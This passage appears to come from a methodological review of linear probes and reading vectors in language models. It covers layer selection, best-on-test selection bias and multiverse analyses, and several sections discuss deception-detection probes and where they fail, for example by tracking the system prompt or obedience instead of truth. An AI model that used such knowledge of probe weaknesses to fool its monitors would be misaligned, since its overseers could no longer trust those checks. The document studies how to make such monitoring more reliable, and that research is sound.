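- **Own prompt.** The model answers factual questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther. The probe scores each answer under the prompt that produced it.
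- **Shared persona prompt.** The probe scores both answers under the persona's prompt, so the prompt no longer gives away which answer is true.
- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer the more likely one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but may answer either way.
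- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a format, such as square brackets. The correct answer breaks it and the wrong answer follows it.

The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Evaluation | Honesty contrast, layer 4 | Honesty contrast, layer 22 | Self-description, layer 5 | Self-description, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompt | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
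| Shared persona prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Persona belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Compliance | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

Moving to the later layer raised one probe's score and lowered the other's on every evaluation, but all ten scores ended up further from 0.5. The early layers mostly carry little signal on these tests. The later ones carry a strong signal that agrees with truth on some tests and opposes it on others, as would happen if the probes tracked something that only sometimes correlates with truth.

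Flipping the sign of the self-description probe wouldn't fix it. At layer 36, the flip would raise its score with the answers' own prompts to 0.804 and its score on persona belief to 1.000, but lower its score on compliance to 0.044. The layer was chosen with role-play data, yet the probe still did poorly on role-play, scoring 0.196 in the evaluation with 15 personas.

The change of rule is a data-dependent choice, because it applied only to the two probes whose layers looked wrong. It is fairly harmless here, because von Klinski and colleagues report both sets of layers and describe the switch as giving the rival probes an advantage over their own.

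The layer also matters less in this study than the training data. The study's new probe and an older lie probe both read layer 20, at the token that ends the model's turn. The older probe was trained on true and false statements, including negated ones. The new one was also trained on questions where the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. On the compliance test, the older probe scored 0.105 and the new one 1.000. That gap is expected, since the added questions target this weakness, but the new probe also did better on the shared persona prompts, scoring 0.976 against 0.885. If the training data don't distinguish truth from obedience, a rule for picking layers that is computed on them will give a perfect score to any layer that tracks obedience.

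### Barring the early layers

Another response to suspiciously good early layers is to exclude them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when prompted to answer honestly and once when prompted to give deliberately false answers, and the probes read the last token of each response. In all four models, the AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of the layers. Kumar suspected that the early layers were encoding the system prompt, so he excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one.

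The bar greatly changed which layer was chosen but had almost no effect on the score. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the median peak over resampled data was layer 6 of 34 when every layer was eligible, with an interval from layer 1 to layer 32. With the bar, the best layer was 33. AUROC stayed above 0.996 past the bar in all four models, so these layers are hard to tell apart by score. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best layer was layer 8 of 26, the first that a 30% bar allows.

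Excluding the early layers probably did not remove the influence of the system prompt. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses still contained the correct answer, because the model failed to lie. A probe that detected false answers should score differently on these failed lies than on successful ones, but the scores were nearly the same. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on failed ones, and in the 27-billion-parameter model, 1.000 and 0.998. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the prompt to deceive, though a probe that detected an intention to deceive would give the same result. The check for failed lies is crude because it looks for the exact reference answer, so a response that said "World War II" counted as a successful lie when the reference was "WWII". Even so, there is no sign that the exclusion worked, and information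 that enters the residual stream early can persist to the last layer.

A bar on early layers is still a reasonable precaution when there is a specific reason to distrust them, as there is for LAT's last-token readings. But nothing in Kumar's curves favours 30% over 20% or 40%, and the high early scores themselves motivated the bar. On Llama 3.3 70B, a 30% bar would exclude every layer before 24, including those used by five of the ten probes in von Klinski and colleagues' main comparison. One of those five is their own layer-20 probe, which performed best. A bar therefore limits the search only if the researcher sets it before seeing the curves, since a bar set later can be adjusted until the layer looks sensible.

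Testing directly for the suspected shortcut, as the shared persona prompt does, would be better than requiring a minimum layer depth. A minimum of 25% of depth would have accepted the honesty-contrast probe at layer 22, despite its AUROC of 0.438, whereas the direct test would have revealed the problem.

The choice among the eligible layers may matter more once the test data change. When Kumar told the 27-billion-parameter model to answer in styles such as pirate or sarcastic, the probe at layer 27 averaged 0.485 over eight styles. In a later experiment, a probe with the same kind of training data at layer 34 averaged 0.918 on the same styles. Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter model's average also rose, from 0.759 to 0.910, with no reported change of layer.

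### Reading layers and steering layers

If adding a vector to the activations changes what the model does, that is some evidence that the model uses the direction. But a layer that reads well may be a poor place to intervene. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), probe accuracy exceeded 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

Billa proposes a different rule for steering, picking the layer where the logit lens is most accurate. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which word it would produce. On five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and completing sequences, its accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For four of the five, steering at the most accurate layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best effect at any layer. For geography,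 accuracy was highest at layer 25, but steering worked best at layer 22, and layer 25 achieved 0.1% of that effect.

Bajwa and Poesio found that the best steering layers came early. They added each layer's vector to a transcript without the behaviour, then asked the model whether the behaviour was present. With $D$ as the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO", they measured

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}}$$

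where "off" and "on" refer to transcripts without and with the behaviour. Zero means that steering did nothing, and one means that it moved the answer by the full difference between the two kinds of transcript. They chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total.

| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
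| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |

The two papers may disagree about depth because they define success differently. Billa measures the probability of the next word, so a vector only has to affect the output. Bajwa and Poesio add the vector to the transcript and read the answer at a later token, so the vector has to be added at an early enough layer for later layers to carry its effect to that token. If that is the reason, neither result identifies a steering depth that applies generally.

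Steering at a layer chosen for its effect on the model's answers may still not change the model's behaviour. When Bajwa and Poesio had the steered model write its own replies, an AI judge saw little change on most of the held-out sets. On sycophancy, the two measures disagreed. At one strength, the difference-of-averages vector lowered the NIE to −0.92, but the judged sycophancy of the replies rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, and the replies became much less coherent.

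Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, measured how well a layer's probe accuracy predicts its steering benefit across all the layers of three speech-recognition models. They trained probes to detect a speaker's sex, age or accent, then steered the activations of groups with more transcription errors towards those of groups with fewer. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between the two was 0.004, and the probe was best at layer 9 but steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the probe was best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

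These two cases may differ partly because Whisper had less room for improvement. Its error rates for men and women differed by only 0.8 percentage points, while HuBERT's rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9. When steering can barely help, ranking the layers by its benefit gives mostly noise, so the ranking is unlikely to correlate with other measures. The benefits were small everywhere, with a largest reduction in errors of 0.7 points across 22 follow-up runs, which Bourrel and colleagues had picked after an exploratory search. In one run with a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as women's from 8% to 99.9%, but the error rate got slightly worse.

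## Why reporting the best-scoring setting overstates accuracy

The simplest way to pick a layer is to score every layer on the test set and report the highest score. That score will be too high on average, even if all the layers are equally good. Measured accuracy depends partly on chance, and the highest of many measurements is usually one that chance has raised. The same applies to a search over token positions, templates or stimuli.

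### How large the bias is

Suppose a researcher tests $K$ settings that all have the same true accuracy $a$, meaning the accuracy they would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a test set of $n$ questions, setting $k$ scores

$$\hat a_k = a + s\,z_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the error and $z_k$ is roughly a draw from a standard normal distribution. With $a = 0.75$ and $n = 100$, $s$ is 0.043, so a setting that is truly 75% accurate will often score 71% or 79%.

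If the errors of different settings are independent, the expected value of the highest score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat a_k\big] = a + s\,m_K, \qquad m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from it. The bias is $s\,m_K$. The table gives this bias in percentage points for settings with a true accuracy of 75%.

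| Settings $K$ | $m_K$ | 100 test questions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 640 | 3.11 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

If every layer of a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B is 75% accurate, the best score would therefore be about 78% on 1,000 questions. With only 25 questions, $s$ is 0.087 and the bias is about 0.18, so the best score would be about 93%. The normal distribution is a rough fit for so few questions because no score can exceed 100%, and an exact calculation gives 91%.

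Zou and colleagues used 25 examples to pick a layer for TruthfulQA. They reported accuracy on other questions, but accuracy on those 25 would have been badly misleading.

The bias from reporting the best score depends more on the size of the test set than on the number of settings tried. Trying four templates and five token positions at each of 32 layers raises the number of settings from 32 to 640, but the bias rises by only half. Quadrupling the test set halves the bias. With 32 independent layers, getting the bias below one percentage point takes about 8,000 questions.

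The bias also shrinks when some settings are much better than others, and is largest when all are equally accurate. For example, if two settings are both 75% accurate, the higher of their scores on 100 questions overstates the accuracy by 2.4 points on average. If one is 80% accurate and the other 70%, the better one scores higher about 95% of the time, and the higher score averages only about 0.1 points above 80%.

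### Settings that make the same mistakes

Independence is a poor assumption for layers. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so if a test set happens to contain questions that suit layer 14, they probably suit layer 15 too. Suppose the errors of any two settings have correlation $r$. Each error then splits into a part $c$ that all settings share and a part $u_k$ of its own:

$$z_k = \sqrt{r}\,c + \sqrt{1-r}\,u_k$$

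The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest, and it averages to zero. Only the separate parts contribute to the bias, which becomes

$$s\,\sqrt{1-r}\;m_K$$

A correlation of 0.9 between the layers' scores multiplies the bias by 0.32. For 32 layers at 75% accuracy, the bias would fall from 2.8 points to 0.9 with 1,000 questions, and from 18 points to about 6 with 25 questions.

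There is an easy way to estimate this from a model's answers. Let $d$ be the share of test questions that one setting gets right and another gets wrong, in either direction. For two settings with the same accuracy, $d = 2a(1-a)(1-r)$. Substituting this into the formula removes both $a$ and $r$:

$$\text{bias} = m_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

With 32 layers and 1,000 questions, the bias is about 1.5 percentage points if each pair of layers disagrees on 10% of the questions, and about 0.7 if each pair disagrees on 2%. In practice, the rate varies between pairs, because distant layers have less in common than neighbouring ones. Putting the most similar pair's rate into the formula gives a lower limit on the bias, and the least similar pair's rate gives an upper limit.

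Picking the best-scoring layer can easily produce a small lead by chance. In Batra and colleagues' small decoder-only models, the best layer beat the last by 1.6 points. Twelve equally good layers that disagreed on a tenth of 500 questions would produce the same lead.

### The same problem in brain scanning

Neuroscientists encountered this problem well before reading vectors existed, in the kind of brain scanning that LAT imitates. A scanner records activity in many thousands of small volumes called voxels. A researcher might select the voxels that respond more strongly to faces than to houses, then use the same recordings to report how strongly those voxels respond to faces. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this circular analysis, or "double dipping", because the same data are used both to select the voxels and to measure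 the effect in them.

If no voxel responds to faces and a researcher keeps the 1% with the highest measured responses, those voxels will average about 2.7 standard errors above zero in the recordings used to select them. In new recordings, they will average about zero. Selecting voxels on one part of the data and measuring their responses on another avoids this bias.

Reporting the best test score from a layer sweep has the same structure, with layers in place of voxels. There are far fewer layers than voxels, so $m_K$ is smaller. But brain researchers usually want to know whether a region responds at all, while reading-vector results often depend on a difference of a few points between two methods, and a small bias can create a difference that size.

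### TruthfulQA with the layer picked two ways

Zou and colleagues report LAT's accuracy on TruthfulQA both at the layer they picked on validation examples and at the layer that scored highest on TruthfulQA itself, which is a rare direct comparison. They do this for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat and three stimulus sets. Each figure in the table is a mean over 15 trials, followed by the standard deviation. Their main results use the validation-picked layer, so the best-on-test figures don't inflate their headline claims.

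| Model | Stimuli | Layer picked on validation | Best layer on test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Science exam questions | 55.0 ± 4.0 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 7B | Model-written examples | 58.9 ± 0.9 | 59.1 ± 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 7B | Six sample questions | 58.2 ± 1.6 | 59.8 ± 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 13B | Science exam questions | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 55.5 ± 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 13B | Model-written examples | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 56.0 ± 2.2 | 2.9 |
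| 13B | Six sample questions | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 70B | Science exam questions | 65.9 ± 3.6 | 68.1 ± 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 70B | Model-written examples | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 70.1 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 70B | Six sample questions | 69.8 ± 0.9 | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 1.2 |

Picking the layer on the test set instead of on validation data gains 3.1 points on average, which is enough to change some conclusions. With the science exam questions, LAT does slightly worse than asking the 13-billion-parameter model directly (50.3%) when the layer is picked on validation data, but 5.2 points better when it is picked on the test set. With the six sample questions, the 7-billion-parameter model beats the 13-billion one by 4.0 points at the layers picked on validation data and loses by 4.4 points at the layers that score best on the test set.

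It would be wrong to treat the whole gain as bias, though. It has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\max_k \hat a_k] - a^*}_{\text{luck}} \;+\; \underbrace{a^* - \mathbb{E}[a_{\text{picked}}]}_{\text{a poor pick}}$$

Here $a^*$ is the true accuracy of the best layer and $a_{\text{picked}}$ is the true accuracy of the layer picked on validation data. The first part is the bias described earlier. The second is the true accuracy lost by picking the wrong layer.

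TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so $s$ is about 1.7 points. If the layers' scores were independent, picking the best layer on the test set would produce a bias from luck of 3.6 to 3.9 points in these models, which is more than the average gain. If any two layers disagreed on a fifth of the questions, the bias would still be 2.3 to 2.7 points. Luck alone could therefore account for the average gain, but not for how the gains vary. The test questions are the same in every row, so luck should add a similar amount whichever stimuli the researcher uses, yet the gain for the 13-billion-parameter model ranges from 2.9 to 10.0 points. Luck should also add the most to the largest model's score, since it has 80 layers to choose from, but that model gains the least.

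In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, truthfulness is easy to read at almost all middle and late layers, so choosing a poor layer lowers accuracy only slightly. In the base version, Zou and colleagues found that accuracy often declines in the later layers, so a poor choice would lower accuracy more. The 13-billion-parameter model's gains suggest that accuracy varies more between its layers than between those of the 7-billion chat model, though Zou and colleagues don't show its accuracy at each layer.

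Twenty-five validation examples are too few to pick the best layer reliably. If errors are independent, a layer that is 75% accurate beats one that is 65% accurate only about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. On the exam questions, the standard deviation across trials was about four points at the layer picked on validation and between 0.4 and 1.6 points at the layer that scored best on test. Taking the maximum of 32 independent scores would by itself cut the spread by about half, but the drop here was larger. Much of the variation between trials therefore probably came from picking a different layer each time.

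More validation examples didn't guarantee a better pick. Zou and colleagues used only five with the model-written stimuli, yet the gains from reporting the best-scoring setting instead were smallest there for all three models. Those examples vary in truthfulness by design, so they may resemble TruthfulQA more closely than science questions do. They may also have been a lucky selection.

The same six sample questions were used to extract the direction and to validate it. A direction in 5,120 dimensions can fit six questions at many layers, so validation accuracy is probably a poor guide to which layer is best. If several layers get all six right, the choice depends on how the code breaks ties. That would explain why the 13-billion-parameter model's score at the validation-picked layer barely varied between trials (0.8 points), since the code would pick the same layer each time.

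At the layer that scored best on the test set, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across trials. Every trial used the same six questions, so the variation presumably comes from how each trial orders or pairs them. Some trials produced much better vectors than others. The 64.2% may therefore be a real accuracy on TruthfulQA for the vectors involved, but a researcher who had only the six questions could not have found those vectors.

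### What a best-on-test score can show

The decomposition above implies that, on average, the true accuracy of the best layer lies between the table's two scores for the validation-picked layer and the best-on-test layer. For the 13-billion-parameter model and the six sample questions, this range is 54.2% to 64.2%, which is too wide to be very informative. For the 70-billion-parameter model with model-written examples, it is 69.8% to 70.1%, and the choice of layer hardly matters.

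The best score is useful as an upper limit for negative findings, because selection bias only makes it too high. If the best of 40 layers scores 52% on a large test set where guessing gives 50%, then no layer separates the classes well with that template and token position.

A high best-on-test score can also show that some layer carries a signal, if the researcher compares it with the best score that guessing would produce. Zou and colleagues applied LAT to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to tell cartoon faces showing an emotion from neutral ones. They report accuracy for the best of 12 layers on 128 test images, and don't mention using separate images to pick the layer. If half the images were neutral and all 12 layers guessed independently, the best layer would average about 57%. Happiness (74.2%), fear (73.4%), anger (72.7%) and surprise (68.8%) are well above this. Sadness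 (61.7%) and disgust (60.9%) are not, because the best of 12 guessing layers would reach 60.9% or more about one time in ten. All the images show the same cartoon character, so they probably contain less information than 128 unrelated images would, which further weakens those two results.

Best-on-test scores are least reliable for comparing methods. A method tested at 40 layers has 40 scores to pick from, while few-shot prompting has one. LAT's 0.8-point lead on CommonsenseQA is small enough to come from this difference. If Zou and colleagues chose the layer using the test labels, picking the best of 40 layers that disagreed on a tenth of 1,000 questions would raise LAT's score by about 1.5 points.

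Even when two methods are given the same number of layers, the comparison unfairly favors the less stable one. The formula implies that picking the best layer inflates a method's score more when its layers disagree more often.

### When picking on test reverses the conclusion

The most systematic measurement of this problem comes from outside language models. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested five public models and one of their own, all trained on large collections of EEG (electrical brain activity recorded from the scalp). At every internal stage of each model, they averaged the activations over tokens and trained a linear probe. They then compared the test score at the stage that did best on validation data with the best test score at any stage.

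They made 36 such comparisons across three benchmarks, using both trained models and untrained copies with random weights. Picking the stage on the test set raised the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. The median increase was 0.017, and ten increases were exactly zero because both methods picked equally good stages. Four large increases, all on the Alzheimer's benchmark, make up more than half of the total.

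| Benchmark | Test recordings | People in the test | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or not (AUROC) | 159 | Four people held out for testing | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| Which of four movements the person imagines (accuracy) | 1,152 | Two people held out for testing | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Which of two movements the person imagines (AUROC) | 2,600 | The same people as in training | 0.011 | 0.041 |

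The gains shrink as the test sets grow, as the formula predicts, but the number of people probably matters as much. The 159 Alzheimer's test recordings are five-second windows from only four people, and recordings from the same person resemble each other. The effective sample size is therefore closer to four than to 159, and a stage that happens to suit those four people will look excellent. The validation data have the same weakness, so using them to pick a stage is also likely to give a poor choice.

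In nine of the 36 comparisons, a middle stage seemed to beat the model's output when Jeon and colleagues picked it on the test set, but the stage picked on validation was worse than the output by more than 0.01. They conclude that the middle stage's advantage in these cases was an artefact of picking on the test set. They are right about middle stages, but their clearest example also shows how badly picking on validation can do. For a model called LuMamba on the Alzheimer's benchmark, the best stage on test had an AUROC of 0.981, the stage picked on validation had about 0.836, and the output, which requires no search, had 0.975.

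Picking the stage on the test set rather than the validation set can also change whether training a model seems to have been worthwhile. Another model, LaBraM, had an AUROC of 0.989 on the same benchmark when Jeon and colleagues picked the stage on the test set, compared with 0.852 for its untrained copies. When they picked stages on the validation set, the trained model scored about 0.81 and two untrained copies scored 0.857 and 0.741, so the trained model was no longer clearly better than random weights.

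A middle stage kept a real advantage after validation in 11 of the 36 comparisons. In Jeon and colleagues' own model, an early stage had an AUROC of 0.708 on the task with two imagined movements, compared with 0.506 at the output, and both ways of picking a stage chose the same one. They had used this benchmark while developing the model, so it isn't a fully independent test, but that doesn't explain a gap of 0.2.

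These models process brain recordings, and unlike LAT, the probes learned from labels. Taking a maximum works the same way mathematically for both, but the size of the gains may not carry over to language models, where test sets often have hundreds or thousands of unrelated questions.

### When the bias is negligible

For some reading vectors, searching over layers adds almost nothing to the score. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fixed one layer per model in advance, about 44% of the way through the model, and later checked ten depths from one eighth to seven eighths. At each depth, they tried six directions, ranging from a close relative of a trained probe to the plain difference of averages. The concepts were whether an answer is true (on TruthfulQA),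 whether a review is positive, and whether the model can answer a question correctly.

For every model and concept, the fixed layer came within 0.006 AUROC of the best of the ten layers. Sadeghi and Becker note that they had picked the best direction at each layer on the same held-out data they reported, so they repeated the check for truth and sentiment, picking the direction on one half of the held-out data and measuring on the other. The largest gap between the fixed layer and the best one was again 0.006, for truth in Qwen (0.961 against 0.967). The best layer changed in only one of the six cases, by a margin of 0.002.

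Searching over these ten depths would have added at most 0.006 to the result at the fixed layer. This figure doesn't measure the bias, because Sadeghi and Becker identified the best layer by the scores they reported. Choosing it that way favours the search, so the layer's true advantage is probably even smaller.

By this formula, choosing the best layer could inflate the scores only slightly. For truth in Llama, the 95% interval that Sadeghi and Becker give for the AUROC implies a standard error of about 0.004. Choosing the best of ten independent layers would then produce a bias of $1.54 \times 0.004$, or about 0.006, and correlated layers would produce less. The standard error is small because the scores are close to 1 and each concept has between 1,000 and 4,000 held-out items. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the 2,938 TruthfulQA answers come in groups of about seven per question, so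 the true standard error is larger, but it would have to be several times larger to matter for a direction with an AUROC of 0.96.

The choice of layer can matter even when the selection bias is small. The AUROC for whether Gemma can reach a correct answer was 0.650 at one eighth of its depth and 0.937 at half. It varies much less from about three eighths of the depth onwards. Both halves of the held-out data also come from the same source, so this check can't detect a layer that works on TruthfulQA but fails on a different kind of statement, as the early layers did on negation.

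In the same study, Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models and measured how much each direction raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. In Gemma's layers 36 and 42, the direction that worked best on the first half pushed the model towards false answers on the second, lowering this margin by 0.022 and 0.028. The difference of averages, which required no selection, raised it by 0.027 and 0.030. Steering had less than a tenth as much effect at these layers as at layer 21, so the effects being compared were too small to measure reliably on about 200 questions.

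## Varying all the choices together

Choosing a setting on separate data removes the bias from reporting the best score, but other defensible settings might still give quite different results. Researchers usually check for this by changing one choice at a time, which works only if each choice has the same effect whatever the others are.

Suppose that reading the last token at layer 8 gives an AUROC of 0.70 (the numbers in this example are invented). Switching to the concept token lowers it to 0.66, and moving to layer 20 instead lowers it to 0.68, so the researcher keeps the original setting. But the concept token at layer 20 might score 0.85. If the two changes simply added up, that combination would score 0.64. The difference is the interaction between the two choices:

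$$I = y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{token}} - y_{\text{layer}} + y_{\text{neither}} = 0.85 - 0.66 - 0.68 + 0.70 = 0.21$$

Reading vectors probably have interactions of this kind, since the best layer in Batra and colleagues' survey depended on the token position.

In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers while varying the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into each step), the network design and the dataset. They estimated each choice's main effect, which is the share of the variation in test accuracy it accounts for on its own, and its total effect, which also includes its interactions with the other choices. The main effects of learning rate and batch size were 0.03 and 0.02, both within error of zero. Their total effects were 0.19 and 0.15, though with errors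 of 0.11. Accuracy held up when the two rose together, but fell when either was too large for the other. Someone who changed only the learning rate could therefore see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that only the starting value worked.

Changing one choice at a time from any one starting point also reaches only 48 of the 2,400 possible combinations of the options in Zou and colleagues' paper.

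### Multiverse analyses and specification curves

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed running every combination of choices, which they called a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the choices and the reasonable options for each, drops combinations whose choices contradict one another, runs the same analysis on the rest and reports every result. For LAT, 600 of the 2,400 combinations drop out, because a prompt without a template has no word naming the concept to read.

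Steegen et al. tried this on a 2013 psychology paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which reported that when women were fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. Analyzing the questionnaires required five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles. Steegen et al. took the alternatives from the same research group's other papers where they could, and got 120 valid combinations for the first of the paper's two studies.

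The published result for that study was significant ($p = .012$), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a $p$-value below .05. The $p$-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they tend to be when there is no effect. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result for religiosity. Most of the fluctuation came from how Steegen et al. classified women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner" and how they defined the fertile days. When they counted these women as being in a relationship, the effect mostly disappeared. When they counted them as single or left them out, the effect was significant under two definitions of the fertile days and absent under another, so the two choices interacted.

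Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, developed a similar method with a standard graph. The researcher identifies every version of the analysis that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots the results, usually from lowest to highest, with marks under each one to show which options produced it. If all the marks for one template are under the high end of the curve, the choice of template strongly affects the results.

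The last step is a joint test of all the results. *Multicurious*, a guide to these methods by Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), describes it as a test of whether a summary such as the median is more extreme than it would be if the effect were zero in every version. For reading vectors, a researcher could get that baseline by repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole grid. The shuffled runs keep the overlap between neighbouring layers, so the test doesn't treat 40 layers as 40 independent pieces of evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues applied their method to three published findings, about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and about hurricanes with female names, and found that one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

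A multiverse analysis takes less compute for reading vectors than for most machine-learning research. One run of the model on a prompt produces the activations at every layer and token, so only a new template or new stimuli require another run. Bell and colleagues had to train a network for each combination, so they tested 224 and fitted a statistical model to predict the rest.

### Two thousand deception probes

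Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied this kind of analysis to 2,000 deception probes for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, trained with different combinations of four choices. Like the honesty-contrast probe, each one learns to tell whether the system prompt asked for honesty or deception, using factual statements that the researchers supply as the model's reply. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

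To measure the influence of each choice they used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among the choices. The share for a choice $A$ is

$$\eta_A^2 = \frac{\sum_j (\bar y_{A(j)} - \bar y)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_j$ is the AUROC of probe $j$, $\bar y$ is the average over all probes, and $\bar y_{A(j)}$ is the average over the probes that have the same option for $A$ as probe $j$.

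| Choice | Options for Gemma 2 9B | Share, Gemma | Share, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 20, 25 and 31 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts | 12 datasets, such as comparisons, causal chains and negations | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | First 5, first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, or chat-format tokens only | 0.6% | 0.3% |
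| Unexplained | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The prompt dominates in both models, even though one is nearly eight times the size of the other. Natarajan and colleagues therefore fixed the layer, the facts and the token rule for the rest of the study and varied only the prompts.

The full grid has $57 \times 3 \times 12 \times 5 = 10{,}260$ combinations, so 2,000 probes cover about a fifth of it. It is also slightly unclear which data the scores come from. The main text describes 150 validation examples, 50 from each of three sets: fictional scenarios that give the model a reason to lie, a game in which it tries to convince a user of something, and direct instructions to deceive. The chart's caption refers instead to the evaluation datasets, of which there are ten, including five from MASK and one on deliberate underperformance in tests.

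On Gemma, the unexplained share is more than eight times the layer's 2.7%. Fitting a logistic regression to fixed activations gives the same probe every time, so little of that share can be noise between runs. Most of it probably comes from how the choices combine, and some may come from the penalty on large weights, which Natarajan and colleagues also tuned. The only interactions they report are minor ones between the prompt and the facts. Still, if layer 20 suited some prompts and layer 31 suited others, that difference would add to the unexplained share without changing the layer's.

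Natarajan and colleagues interpret the dominance of the prompt as evidence that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the statement is about, but the variance shares can't establish this. The prompts supply the labels, so a new pair of prompts changes what the probe learns to tell apart, and the prompt would dominate even if the probes tracked only the wording of the instructions. Of the 57 pairs, 34 only reword the contrast between honesty and dishonesty, while 16 each target a type of deception, such as white lies or forgery. If the 34 rewordings differed from each other as much as the 16 types did, wording would be the better explanation. The probe with the default prompts flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which is already some reason to doubt that it detects an intention to deceive.

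The 16 types also raise the question of which options belong in one multiverse. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible options, each of which a researcher could justify alone, from equivalent options, which measure the same thing about equally well. A probe for white lies and a probe for forgery are both defensible, but they target different concepts. Some of the 70.6% therefore reflects differences between concepts rather than arbitrary choices, which makes the figure compatible with Poulis and colleagues' finding that rewording a question about truth hardly changed the direction.

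### Variance shares depend on the options tried

The 2.7% share depends on which layers the analysis includes, so it doesn't show that the layer hardly matters. The table below gives invented AUROCs for two prompts at four layers.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Prompt B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With only layers 20, 25 and 31 included, the six scores average 0.70. The two prompts average 0.80 and 0.60, so each score's prompt average is 0.10 away from 0.70, and the six squared distances add up to 0.06. The layers average 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68, and their squared distances, also counted once per score, add up to 0.0016. The total is 0.0616, so the prompt accounts for 97% of the variance and the layer for 3%.

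| Layers in the analysis | Prompt | Layer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 25 and 31 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 5, 20, 25 and 31 | 37% | 51% | 12% |

Adding layer 5 makes layer the most important choice, although the original six scores are unchanged. It also introduces an interaction, because the prompt changes the score by 0.20 at the later layers but has no effect at layer 5.

Layers 20, 25 and 31 lie between 48% and 74% of the way through Gemma 2 9B, whereas the reversal on negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came between 13% and 31% of the way through. A sweep that starts at 48% can't show a change that early, so the small share for the layer doesn't contradict the large effects found over full depth. It supports only the narrower conclusion that the choice among these three middle-to-late layers matters much less than the choice among these 57 prompts.

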